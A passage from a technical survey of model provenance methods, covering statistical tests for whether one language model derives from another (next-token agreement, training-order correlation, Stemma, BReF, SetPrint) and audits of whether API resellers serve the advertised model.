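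The correction matters little in this test because the source must beat every control. If it has no real lead over control A, the check against A alone prevents a flag at least 95% of the time, no matter how many other controls there are.

### What the p-value means

Only the choice of prompts is random in this calculation. The p-value is the probability that the prompts would produce a lead at least this large if the source had no real lead over that control. A p-value of 0.003 therefore doesn't mean that the suspect has a 0.3% chance of being independent, or that the test would flag 0.3% of independent models.

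With enough prompts, any real lead over a control becomes statistically significant, however small. In the example where control A agreed on 430 prompts, suppose the tester sends 3,000 prompts and the suspect still agrees on 46% and control A on 43%. The z rises to 2.34 and the p-value falls to 0.01, so the test flags the suspect, although the models are no more alike than before.

An independent suspect will agree with one model, among the source and the controls, more than with the others. If that model happens to be the source, a tester with unlimited prompts will wrongly flag the suspect. By the formula from the ModelDiff section, this would happen to 1 in 11 independent models if the source and ten controls were all of the same kind. The 5% significance level doesn't limit this error. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that only experiments can show how well similarity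 indicates derivation.

### Results on more than 600 models

Nikolić and colleagues built two benchmarks from popular models on Hugging Face. Bench-A has ten pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters (weights) and ten fine-tuned versions of each. Bench-B has 57 smaller pretrained models, 383 models derived from them and 148 with no known relation to any of the others.

In the main experiments, the tester didn't know which pretrained model might be the suspect's source. The test picked the pretrained model that agreed most with the suspect and checked whether it led all the others, so the pretrained models served as both candidates and controls.

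| Prompts | Bench-A: derived models found | Bench-A: precision | Bench-B: derived models found | Bench-B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81% | 100% | 56% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 99% | 68% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 98% | 77% | 92% |

With 3,000 prompts, the test found 89% of the derived models in Bench-A and 82% in Bench-B. More prompts could add little, because the true parent was the most similar model in only 93% and 89% of cases, respectively. Precision fell as the number of prompts rose, because the test began to pick up small similarities unrelated to derivation.

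Bench-A can't measure how often the test flags an independent model, because all 100 suspects derive from one of the ten candidates. A false positive there means naming the wrong parent. In Bench-B, the figures for 2,000 prompts imply about 295 correct flags and 26 wrong ones. If all 26 were for the 148 independent models, the false-positive rate would be about 17%. The true rate is probably lower, because some of the wrong flags may be for derived models that the test matched with the wrong parent. Some flags counted as wrong may also be correct, since Nikolić and colleagues inferred part of the family relations in Bench-B from model names, descriptions and similar weights.

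Naming one possible parent in advance raised precision to almost 100%. But the wrong parents were chosen at random, whereas a real accuser usually names a model because the suspect resembles it.

The test also did well on newer models. *Witness Overlap* used it to screen 16 families and reported that it found 91% of 160 derived models with 99.3% precision, which implies one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. Each unrelated pair consisted of a derived model and the base model of a different family, so these are easy cases too.

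The suspect and the source must also receive the prompts in the same form. Zhang and colleagues re-tested the method and found an AUC of 0.988 when every model received raw text, but 0.556 when many suspects received the text inside a chat template.

### Choosing controls and prompts

Controls built for different tasks than the source, such as general chatbots when the source is a coding model, make false accusations more likely. A control that derives from the source or was trained on very similar data may agree with the suspect almost as often as the source does, in which case the test will miss a real derivation.

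Nikolić and colleagues measured the effect of using fewer controls by drawing smaller sets at random. With four controls, precision fell to 55% on Bench-A and below 10% on Bench-B, whose models are more varied and include some for medicine and coding. For their main results, they used every pretrained model in the benchmark as a control, without matching controls to particular sources. A tester who knows the source's speciality would probably need fewer controls.

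The tester can also use fewer queries by drawing 64 random prompts at a time and keeping only the one that best separates the known models, especially those that have agreed most so far. Pairs of pretrained models in Bench-B agreed 33% of the time on average on ordinary prompts, but only 6% on the selected ones. With selected prompts, the test needed about 500 to do as well as it had with 3,000 ordinary ones. But the selected prompts are not an independent random sample, so the p-values lose their usual guarantee.

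### Siblings and shared training data

Two fine-tuned versions of the same public model may agree more with each other than with any unrelated control. Adding the public model as a control should often prevent a false accusation, because each version would normally be closer to the public model than to the other version.

A model's true base is not always its closest match. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) ranked 33 candidates by similarity to each of five models that DeepSeek had made by further training other companies' models. The true base came first once and second four times. In two of those four cases, the closest candidate was another fine-tuned version of the same base. If the owner of such a version claimed that the suspect was derived from it, even using the true base as a control might not clear the suspect.

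Shared training data can have an equally strong effect. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied Nikolić and colleagues' test to two Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI had trained the models separately on nearly the same text, one with duplicate passages and the other without.

| Compared with Pythia-1.4B | Relation | Same next token |
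|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned version 1 | derived | 82.1% |
| Fine-tuned version 2 | derived | 77.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B-deduped | independent | 79.8% |
| The ten pretrained models in Bench-A | independent | 49–65% |

The p-value for the independent Pythia pair was about 0.00001, so the test would have flagged them as related. No threshold on agreement could flag both fine-tuned versions without also flagging the independent model. Kuditipudi and colleagues took their prompts from the shared training text, which probably increased the agreement. But Nikolić and colleagues used ordinary prompts and also saw high agreement between the medium and large versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained separately. They agreed 64% of the time, about twice the average.

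Wu and colleagues found the same problem with a more detailed measure. For each of 250 questions, they compared the 20 tokens that two models ranked highest near the end of their internal calculations. The average overlap was 0.48 for models trained separately on identical data, 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases, and 0.22 for pairs with no documented relationship. After they subtracted the overlap that any two prompts would produce, the first two averages were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33. Each of these two comes from only three pairs, so their order means little, but shared data alone can clearly produce as much similarity as deriving one model from another.

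A control trained on the same data would help in such a case. A tester could find or train one for EleutherAI's models, because EleutherAI publishes its training data. Nobody outside the company could do this for most commercial models, because their training data isn't public.

### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its texts. Developers normally shuffle their training texts at random, and a model tends to memorize the texts from late in training slightly better than those from early on. A derived model inherits this pattern. An independent model may have been trained on the same texts, but in a different order. The test has four steps.

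1. The owner of the source takes a random sample of its training texts and notes when the source saw each one.
2. The owner obtains the log-probability that the suspect gives to each text.
3. The owner subtracts the log-probability that an independent reference model gives to the same text, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.
4. The owner calculates the rank correlation between these differences and the training order. A clearly positive correlation counts as evidence of derivation.

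For example, suppose the source was trained on four texts in the order A, B, C, D, and the suspect gives the lowest probability to A, then B, then C, and the highest to D. If the suspect is independent of the source's training run, the shuffle was equally likely to produce any of the 24 possible orders, and only one matches the suspect's ranking. The p-value is therefore 1/24, or about 0.04.

With more texts, the owner can reshuffle the order *m* times and count how many of the reshuffled orders correlate with the suspect's probabilities at least as strongly as the real one. If the count is *c*, then

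p = (*c* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

The randomness in this test comes from the source's training run, so the null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of that run. Unlike the test of Nikolić and colleagues, this one guarantees that an owner who flags suspects with p-values of 0.01 or less has at most a 1% chance of flagging any particular independent model, whatever data that model was trained on.

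The method could also distinguish models derived from the source from its siblings, which are other models fine-tuned from the same public model. The source's owner can use the order of its fine-tuning texts, which a sibling was not trained on. The experiments used the order of pretraining texts, so they don't show whether a short round of fine-tuning has a large enough effect to detect.

### What the order test found

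Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, all derived from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. They report p-values of roughly 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. At a threshold of 0.001, the test would flag 38 of the 41. The three it would miss are fine-tuned versions of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, with p-values of 0.03, 0.33 and 0.64. Their developers had trained them so heavily on new material that they became much worse at predicting ordinary text. None of the 41 is a surrogate, so the test's true-positive rate for distillation remains unknown.

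The test also revealed that someone had apparently published the wrong model under the name Pythia-2.8B-deduped. According to its documentation, the model was trained on the text without duplicates, but its probabilities showed no correlation with the order of that text. They correlated very strongly with the order of the text that includes duplicates (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. For the Pythia models, Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens. A good reference model helps considerably. With 20 million tokens, the p-value for one Pythia model tested against its own training order was 0.21 without a reference model and about 10⁻¹⁹ with a closely matched one.

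If the suspect model returns only text, the owner can send it the beginning of each training passage and check whether it produces the actual next token. In a test on an unaltered OLMo model, one query for each of three million passages gave a p-value of 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test on 64 million tokens through a commercial interface would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

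Getting the records is a bigger obstacle than the price. The owner must have shuffled the training texts and kept both the texts and their order, and an outside judge would need to see at least some of these records. Companies may refuse to share them because of copyright claims or competition, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

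The guarantee also assumes that the record is genuine. An accuser could rank some texts by the suspect model's probabilities and present that ranking as the training order. A timestamped commitment to the order, made before the suspect model existed, would prevent this.

### A set of possible ancestors

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to limit the opposite error, missing a true ancestor, in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*. Their method takes a list of candidate models and returns a set meant to include every true ancestor on the list with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.

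1. The tester measures the suspect's distance from each candidate, for example as the share of prompts on which their next tokens differ.
2. The tester tests the null hypothesis that all the candidates are equally far from the suspect. To do this, the tester repeatedly shuffles each prompt's results among the candidates and counts how often the closest one comes out at least as close as it really was.
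3. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, the tester moves the closest candidate into the set and repeats the test on the rest.
4. The tester stops when the remaining candidates are statistically indistinguishable.

The guarantee holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. It also requires independent prompts and candidates that don't all give identical results. Most importantly, the proof assumes that similarity indicates ancestry, because it defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest average distance from the suspect. If a sibling is closer than the real source, the guarantee applies to the sibling's inclusion in the set.

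The same definition counts all ancestors as equally close, but Qiu and colleagues found that models resemble their parents more than their grandparents. The guarantee doesn't cover ancestors that aren't on the list.

Another weakness of the promised 95% is that the 5% significance level doesn't limit how often the method stops too early and misses an ancestor. It only limits how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis, which here means adding a candidate when all are equally distant. With unlimited prompts, the test would detect every difference and never stop too early, but the proof doesn't bound how often it does so with a finite number. Consistent with this, when Qiu and colleagues loosened the significance level, the sets included all the true ancestors more often, although the promised probability had gone down.

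Qiu and colleagues tested 455 models from Hugging Face, usually with 100,000 prompts. When 2 of 50 candidates were true ancestors, their method's set included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. Using next tokens on the pairs from Bench-A, their method found 92% of the derived models with 99% precision, compared with 89% and 97% for the test of Nikolić and colleagues.

The results for suspects with no ancestor on the list are harder to explain. The average p-value was above 0.85, so the method usually returned an empty set, correctly. But unrelated models differ widely in how often they agree with a suspect, and 100,000 prompts are easily enough to detect those differences. The procedure as described would therefore be expected to reject the null hypothesis and add unrelated models to the set. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a tester should check the method on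 suspects known to be independent before relying on an empty set to conclude that a suspect has no ancestor on the list.

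## Stemma: comparing language models by their multiple-choice decisions

The next-token test counts two models as disagreeing when one continues a sentence with "surgery" and the other with "operation". Zhang and colleagues avoid such differences in wording by asking multiple-choice questions. In their test, Stemma, a model picks one of four options, which serve as labels. The name comes from stemmatics, the study of how scribes copied manuscripts, in which scholars treat an unusual reading shared by two copies as a sign that both descend from one original.

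### Choosing 40 questions from 3,000

The owner of the source model starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions with four options each.

1. The owner looks for a prompt format in which the model gives usable answers, trying six formats on 100 other questions. The owner drops any format in which the model gives one letter more than 70% of the time, then keeps the one that produces the most readable answers.
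2. The owner asks each of the 3,000 questions four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter.
3. The owner records which option the source prefers and by what margin. The margin is the option's log-probability minus that of its closest rival.
4. The owner keeps a question only if the source picks the same wrong option in at least three of the four orders and the average margin isn't negative. An unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, must also pick that option in at most one order.
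5. The owner ranks the remaining questions and keeps the top 40.

Suppose the source wrongly picks zinc in three orders, with margins of 1.5, 1.1 and 1.0, and another metal in the fourth, where zinc trails by 0.4. The average margin is 0.8, so zinc is typically about e^0.8, or 2.2, times as probable as its closest rival. The question passes if Phi-3.5-mini picks zinc at most once.

The ranking score is

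score(*q*) = clip(*z*(*r*), −2, 2) − 0.5 × *z*(*b*),

where *r* is the average margin and *b* is the share of Phi-3.5-mini's four answers that match the source's. The function *z* gives the number of standard deviations from the average of the remaining questions, and clip stops a huge margin from counting for more than two of them. After the filter, *b* can only be 0 or 0.25, so the ranking depends mostly on the margin.

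IPGuard places its inputs just past a decision boundary, but Stemma looks for wrong answers well inside a decision region, because further training is less likely to change them.

### The alignment score

The suspect only has to return text. The tester first finds a suitable prompt format for it, then asks the 40 questions in all four orders, which gives 160 answers. A program reads the chosen letter from each reply, and an unreadable reply counts as a mismatch. The alignment score is the share of answers that match the source's:

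*A*(*S*, *T*) = (1/160) Σ_q Σ_π **1**[*d*_T(*q*, π) = *h*_S(*q*)].

Here *h*_S(*q*) is the source's usual option for question *q*, and *d*_T(*q*, π) is the suspect's option when the tester presents the question in order π. A suspect that gives the source's option 120 times scores 0.75, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of the selection with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B as the source. On 40 random questions, its instruction-tuned version chose the same option 32 times and Qwen3-1.7B, which they count as unrelated, 21 times. On the 40 selected questions, the instruction-tuned version matched 39 times and Qwen3-1.7B 10 times, no more than a random guesser would. (For this illustration they averaged each model's option probabilities over the four orders, so the counts are out of 40 instead of 160.)

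They also measured how much each part of the selection adds across their whole benchmark.

| Selection of the 40 questions | AUC | Related pairs caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.751 | 14% |
| Random, from the source's mistakes | 0.844 | 44% |
| Random, from those that pass every filter | 0.948 | 67% |
| Highest-ranked | 0.967 | 88% |

Using the source's mistakes helps here, as it does with image classifiers, but most of the remaining shared mistakes are probably common to many models. Removing low-confidence answers and those that Phi-3.5-mini also gives raises the share of related pairs detected from 44% to 67%.

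One unrelated model seems to be enough for this step. Replacing Phi-3.5-mini with either of two others left the AUC at about 0.96, and using all three raised it only to 0.973. The choice of questions mattered more. With two common-sense question sets, the test caught 71% and 58% of related pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that factual questions work better because they have clearer boundaries between right and wrong answers.

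### Results on 770 pairs

The benchmark contains 56 public models, each with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, in seven families of eight. Each family has a pretrained model, an instruction-tuned version and six further variants. Zhang and colleagues used the 14 pretrained and instruction-tuned models as sources and compared each with the other 55 models. This gives 98 pairs from the same family and 672 from different families.

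Stemma's AUC was 0.967. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which allows at most six false positives among the 672 unrelated pairs, it identified 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). At least 93% of the pairs it flagged were therefore related, but that share would be much lower in a search through mostly unrelated models.

Two models count as a related pair here if they belong to the same family, even if the suspect wasn't derived from the source. In seven of the 98 pairs, the suspect is the pretrained model the source was built on, and in others the two models are siblings. A high score is therefore evidence of common ancestry, but it doesn't show that the suspect was derived from the source.

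The false-positive rate may also be higher for the most similar competitors. Three of the seven families are Qwen models, which have similar designs and training recipes and account for 96 of the unrelated pairs. If all six false alarms came from these pairs, their false-positive rate would be about 6%. Zhang and colleagues don't report which pairs produced the false alarms, so the 1% rate may not apply to a dispute between two such models.

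Stemma's threshold for 1% false positives also comes from the same pairs used to report its result, whereas an accuser would have to fix it beforehand. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) illustrates the risk with a test that compares how many tokens two services count in the same prompt. The test made no errors on the pairs used to develop it. On new pairs, with the threshold fixed, it could judge only half, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs. Stemma has a more plausible basis than token counts, but it also needs to be tested on new pairs with a fixed threshold.

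In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the weights of the seven instruction-tuned models unchanged but ran them in 11 other setups. In one, the model was told to impersonate Stephen Hawking. In others, it was given retrieved passages or its words were sampled more randomly. Stemma's AUC was 0.995, and it detected 93.5% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. This task is easier than the main benchmark because none of the suspect models had been fine-tuned further.

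### Fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled models

Zhang and colleagues don't break the results down by type of derivation, but their list of models shows what the 98 related pairs contain.

| Suspect model | Related pairs |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model or adapter | 44 |
| Merged model | 14 |
| Quantised model | 14 |
| Distilled model | 12 |
| Pretrained or instruction-tuned model | 14 |

Stemma missed 12 related pairs, the same as the number with a distilled suspect. The pairs it missed could include all, some or none of those with a distilled suspect.

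Even a full breakdown wouldn't show whether Stemma recognises surrogates. The distilled models in this benchmark are members of a family that were trained further on text from a different, usually stronger, model. One is a Mistral model trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek model. It is labelled a relative of Mistral, whose weights it inherited, so for this purpose it is a fine-tuned model. A test of surrogates would have to treat the model that supplied the text as the source, and no pair in the benchmark is designed to do this.

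*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives results by type of suspect model for four older black-box methods. Its benchmark, LeaFBench, pairs 13 source models with 149 suspects, some of which are the same model run with different settings. The AUC was between 0.52 and 0.57 for distilled models, which is close to chance, and at best 0.74 for quantised models. The distilled models probably inherited weights from their source models, since two methods that compare weights directly recognised them perfectly. Surrogates with no inherited weights are likely to be at least as hard for the older black-box methods to recognise.

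### The effect of prompt format

Pretrained models learn to continue text, so a tester can send one an unfinished sentence unchanged. A chat model normally receives the same sentence inside a chat template, which marks who is speaking and may add instructions. The template for the Qwen2.5 chat models, for example, adds a statement that the model is a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud.

The template changes what the model is likely to write next. Given "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", a pretrained model will probably continue with "operation" or "procedure". A chat model may instead begin a reply such as "It looks like your sentence is incomplete", so its first token reveals little about how it would have continued the sentence.

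Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on Stemma, the next-token test of Nikolić and colleagues, and three other methods. LLMmap asks each model eight fixed questions, converts its answers into a list of numbers, and compares the lists. LLMPrint adds text to a prompt so that the source prefers one of two words, then checks whether the suspect prefers the same one. ZeroPrint, from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), measures how replacing words in a question changes a model's answers.

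In the first experiment, every model received prompts in its recommended format, which was raw text for eight of the 56 models and a chat template for the other 48. In the second, every model received raw text. Each percentage is the share of related pairs detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Method | Recommended formats: AUC | Caught | All raw text: AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 88% | 0.965 | 90% |
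| Next-token test | 0.556 | 19% | 0.988 | 82% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19% | 0.807 | 13% |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10% | 0.652 | 4% |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 7% | 0.625 | 8% |

The next-token test went from nearly perfect to nearly useless, although the models hadn't changed. The 0.556 combines two situations. In one, the source was a pretrained model, and the AUC was 0.461, slightly worse than chance. In this situation, 48 of the 49 related suspects received a chat template while the source received raw text. The unrelated suspects included six or seven models that also received raw text, and these probably agreed with the source more often than the related suspects did.

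When the source was an instruction-tuned model, both it and most of its relatives used chat templates, but the AUC rose only to 0.722, compared with 0.991 for the same sources with raw text. Using a template for both models therefore doesn't solve the problem, perhaps because chat models tend to begin their replies to an unfinished sentence in similar ways, whatever their ancestry.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the next-token test. Zhang and colleagues used only the matching rate and applied one threshold to every pair, without the original test's control models. A chat template would reduce the suspect's agreement with both the source and the raw-text controls, so the original test might miss more derived models without falsely flagging many more unrelated ones. The single threshold also matters in the raw-text experiment. With separate thresholds for pretrained and instruction-tuned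 sources, the next-token test would have identified 89 of the 98 related pairs and Stemma 88. Stemma's advantage is that its results hardly depend on the prompt format.

LLMPrint was also at a disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues ran it with a third of the word pairs and a fifth of the optimisation steps. The full version would have taken more than 240 days on one graphics processor.

A published error rate therefore applies only to the prompt format used to measure it. Nikolić and colleagues present their results as evidence that provenance testing works with API access alone. But many commercial interfaces accept only chat messages and apply a template that the customer can't remove. A tester using such an interface should first run the whole procedure on known relatives and known independent models through the same kind of interface.

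Prompt format may also help explain why Shao and colleagues found that black-box methods did much worse when the source was a pretrained model. They attributed this to the greater randomness of such models' outputs. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that format was the problem for the next-token test, since using raw text raised its AUC for pretrained sources from 0.461 to 0.993. Raw text raised LLMmap's AUC only from 0.480 to 0.577, so randomness or something else must account for most of that method's difficulty.

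### Ways to lose the match

Zhang and colleagues didn't test deliberate evasion, but they point out that an owner who knew where the questions came from could change the model's behaviour on that kind of question. This might be easy with MMLU, because all the fingerprint answers are wrong. Training the suspect on the correct answers would remove matches and improve its score on a popular benchmark. A developer could do this without meaning to hide anything, for instance if MMLU questions were in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing questions from several collections or writing private ones.

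The suspect must also be capable enough to answer multiple-choice questions consistently, which rules out some weaker models. The owner needs the source's probabilities to calculate the margins. Someone comparing two commercial services could perhaps get those probabilities from an interface that returns log-probabilities for a few candidate tokens, since the four answer letters would usually be among them, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try this.

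The Stemma paper warns that people could misuse the method to support false claims, and that a score shouldn't be the only basis for an accusation. The accuser chooses the questions, so a judge would need the same checks as with image fingerprints.

### Comparing how answers change

Another approach is to make small changes to a question and compare how two models' answers shift. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, do this with multiple-choice probabilities. They take 971 questions and make 13 small edits to each, such as adding a space or writing "(A)" instead of "A.". For each edit and option, they calculate

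log *p*(option after the edit) − log *p*(option before the edit).

If an option's probability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the result is log 2, or 0.69. With 13 edits and four options, each question gives 52 such numbers. For each pair of models, Stemma selects the 25 questions on which both react most strongly and calculates the cosine similarity of the two sets of numbers.

The method, BReF, ranked the documented parent first for all 22 suspects, from 19 candidates that included close relatives. Counting matching answers on the same questions did so for 14. But BReF's perfect result is somewhat fragile. Using 100 questions instead of 25 lowered it to 19, and reordering the options lowered it to between 18 and 20. BReF separated parents perfectly from models in other families, but less well from siblings and other close relatives, with an AUC of 0.897. Every suspect had a parent among the candidates,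 so the experiment doesn't show how often BReF would wrongly identify a parent when none was present. BReF also needs the suspect's probabilities for all four options.

Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, compare changes in ordinary written answers, so their method works when both models return only text.

1. The tester takes four programming tasks and cuts each to its first 20 words.
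2. The tester makes four versions of each task by swapping neighbouring letters in five words.
3. The tester collects ten answers to each original and each altered task, or 200 answers per model.
4. A separate program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tester averages the ten lists for each task.
5. The tester subtracts the average for the original task from the average for each altered version and scales the result to length 1. This gives 16 changes per model.

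If *r*ᵢ(*S*) and *r*ᵢ(*T*) are the source's and suspect's changes for altered task *i*, and *r̄*(*S*) and *r̄*(*T*) are their averages over all 16, the score is

τ = (1/16) Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ(*S*) − *r̄*(*S*)) · (*r*ᵢ(*T*) − *r̄*(*T*)).

Subtracting the averages removes the part of a model's response that is the same for every misspelling. Suppose there are two altered tasks and the source's changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An unrelated model that reacts to both tasks with the same change, (0.71, 0.71), has an average similarity of 0.71 to the source before the subtraction. After the subtraction, both its changes are zero, so its score is zero, while a derived model with the same changes as the source scores 0.5.

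On LeaFBench, SetPrint had an AUC of 0.776 and detected 40.3% of derived models at a 1% false-positive rate. Without subtracting the averages, it detected 33.3%. ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.721 and detected 32.0% in the same researchers' tests. REEF, which examines the models' internal activations, had an AUC of 0.896 and detected 63.4%.

When Han and colleagues shuffled the suspect's changes among the four versions of each task, the AUC fell only to 0.746. Shuffling them across all the tasks reduced it to 0.494, about chance. Most of the evidence therefore seems to come from how a model reacts to misspellings in a particular task, and less from exactly which letters were swapped.

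Nobody has tested Stemma and SetPrint on the same models, so their results of 87.8% and 40.3% aren't directly comparable. ZeroPrint was tested in both studies and scored lower on Stemma's benchmark (0.617) than on LeaFBench (about 0.72). This suggests that Stemma's better result isn't due to an easier collection of models, although a collection that is hard for ZeroPrint could still be easy for a multiple-choice test. SetPrint has the practical advantage of needing no probabilities from either model, so an outsider could use it to compare two commercial services. However, it would miss about three in five derived models at the stricter threshold.

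## Checking which model an API serves

Customers who reach a language model through a reseller can't see which model answers them, and the reseller can save money by passing their requests to a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) checked 24 unofficial endpoints and found that 11 failed a fingerprint test for the advertised model. Some of the 11 may still serve that model, because such tests can give false alarms.

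An auditor wants to know whether a service runs the model it claims to run. A fine-tuned copy of that model should pass a test for derivation but fail this one. The two kinds of error are also reversed from a derivation test. The auditor flags a service when its answers differ too much from the claimed model's, so a false positive is a service that runs the claimed model but is flagged as different.

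### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues introduced equality testing for language models, which compares a set of answers from the claimed model with a set from the service.

1. The auditor chooses 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from both, using the same sampling settings.
2. For every two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, if the service returns plain text).
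3. The auditor averages these counts for pairs within the claimed model's set, for pairs within the service's set, and for pairs with one answer from each.
4. The distance between the two sets is

(average within the first set) + (average within the second set) − 2 × (average across the sets).

This distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and the rule for comparing two answers is called its kernel. Suppose each answer is 50 tokens long. On average, two answers from the claimed model match at 12 positions, two from the service match at 14, and an answer from the model matches one from the service at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the service ran the claimed model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to 0.

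To check whether a distance of 6 could easily arise by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If 1% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected quantised and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time across the different alterations. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They counted both precisions as legitimate and flagged only the 11 endpoints that differed from both. Sampling chance can't explain that many, because they used a 1% significance level and required at least half of ten repeated tests to reject an endpoint.

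A real difference in the text may have a trivial cause. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found a service that the MMD test rejected every time. Its answers lacked a leading space, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

Their own test sends an ordinary prompt once to the service and 100 times to a local copy of the claimed model, then checks where the service's answer ranks among the copy's. If the service is running the claimed model, its ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly. The test requires the claimed model's weights, so it works only for open models. For two of the three models they tried, neither test could reliably detect an 8-bit version.

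### When another model takes over a conversation

Both tests use single prompts, but customers often have long conversations. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied a relay (a reseller that passes requests on) that answers the first four turns with the claimed model and the rest with a cheaper substitute. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with every message, so later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens, and switching models after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

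The conversations began with 200 real user requests. Tian fixed the later user messages in advance so they couldn't depend on any model's replies. A neural classifier, trained to recognise 11 models by their writing, flagged a reply if it looked less like the claimed model than about 95% of that model's own replies did. The table shows how often the classifier flagged the substitute's first reply.

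| Claimed model and substitute | Substitute's own conversation | After the switch | After the switch, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, MiniMax M3 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
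| GPT-6.1 Sol, MiniMax M3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Retraining the classifier on conversations with a switch usually helped somewhat, but not when MiniMax replaced Sonnet, because the classifier was never trained to recognise MiniMax. The size of the loss also depends on the claimed model. When Sol was the claimed model, DeepSeek and Luna remained easy to detect, but MiniMax was harder to detect even in its own conversation.

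The substitute had picked up the style of the earlier turns. The switch raised the classifier's log-odds for the claimed model by an average of 6.5, which multiplies the odds by nearly 700. Much of this shift disappeared when another model restated the earlier replies in its own words. When a third model rewrote them in its own style, the substitute's next reply moved towards that third model. Hardly any of this was verbatim copying. Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's sequences of about eight words came from the earlier turns, and hiding them from the classifier made no difference.

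A model can come to resemble another when its context contains the other's text, even without training on that text. Someone testing for derivation should therefore query the suspected derivative in a new conversation that contains no text from the source model.

### Honest models that fail the test

An auditor can also interrupt the conversation with a test question, such as a request to flip a coin or choose a random digit. Models strongly favor certain answers to such questions, and the earlier turns don't make a substitute favor the same answers as the claimed model. Tian detected every substitute with random-choice questions, both before and after the switch.

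The tests also flagged models that had not been swapped. Tian set a threshold that flagged 5% of each model's answers in new conversations, then asked the same questions late in long ones. Of nine models, the test wrongly flagged Gemma-3-27B at a rate of 100%, MiniMax at 53%, Haiku at 34%, Sonnet at 28% and Qwen3-32B at 24%. When asked for a random digit, Gemma answered 3 in 94% of cases in new conversations but 7 in 77% of cases in long ones.

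The MMD test did worse. When only the references came from new conversations, it rejected each of the nine honest models in 55% to 100% of repetitions. When both sets of answers came from new conversations, it rejected them in 1% to 11% of repetitions.

The missed substitutes and the false alarms both occurred because the auditor compared replies from partway through a conversation with replies from the start of one. The earlier conversation made the substitute's writing more like the claimed model's, so the classifier missed it. It also changed the genuine model's answers from those it gives in a new conversation, so the MMD test detected a real difference that was mistaken for a sign of substitution.

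### Ranking a reply among replies to the same conversation

Tian's remedy, called LINEUP, gives the references the same history.

1. The auditor picks a turn and sends the conversation up to that point to the claimed model's official service several times.
2. The auditor scores the relay's reply and these references by how much each resembles the claimed model's writing.
3. The auditor notes how the relay's reply ranks.
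4. The auditor repeats this for several turns and combines the ranks.

Suppose there are 19 references and the relay is honest. All 20 replies then come from the same model, with the same settings and the same conversation before them. The replies are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the relay's reply with any reference wouldn't change the probability of the set. Each reply is therefore equally likely to have the lowest score, if ties are broken at random, so an honest relay's reply ranks last 1/20 of the time, or 5%.

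The argument holds for any score, even a useless one, and for any history, even one partly generated by a substitute model. With a poor score, the auditor misses more substitutes but doesn't make more false accusations.

References cost money, so Tian used four per turn, which means that an honest reply ranks last one time in five. To combine turns, Tian converts each rank into a number

*u* = (*r* + *V*) / (*m* + 1),

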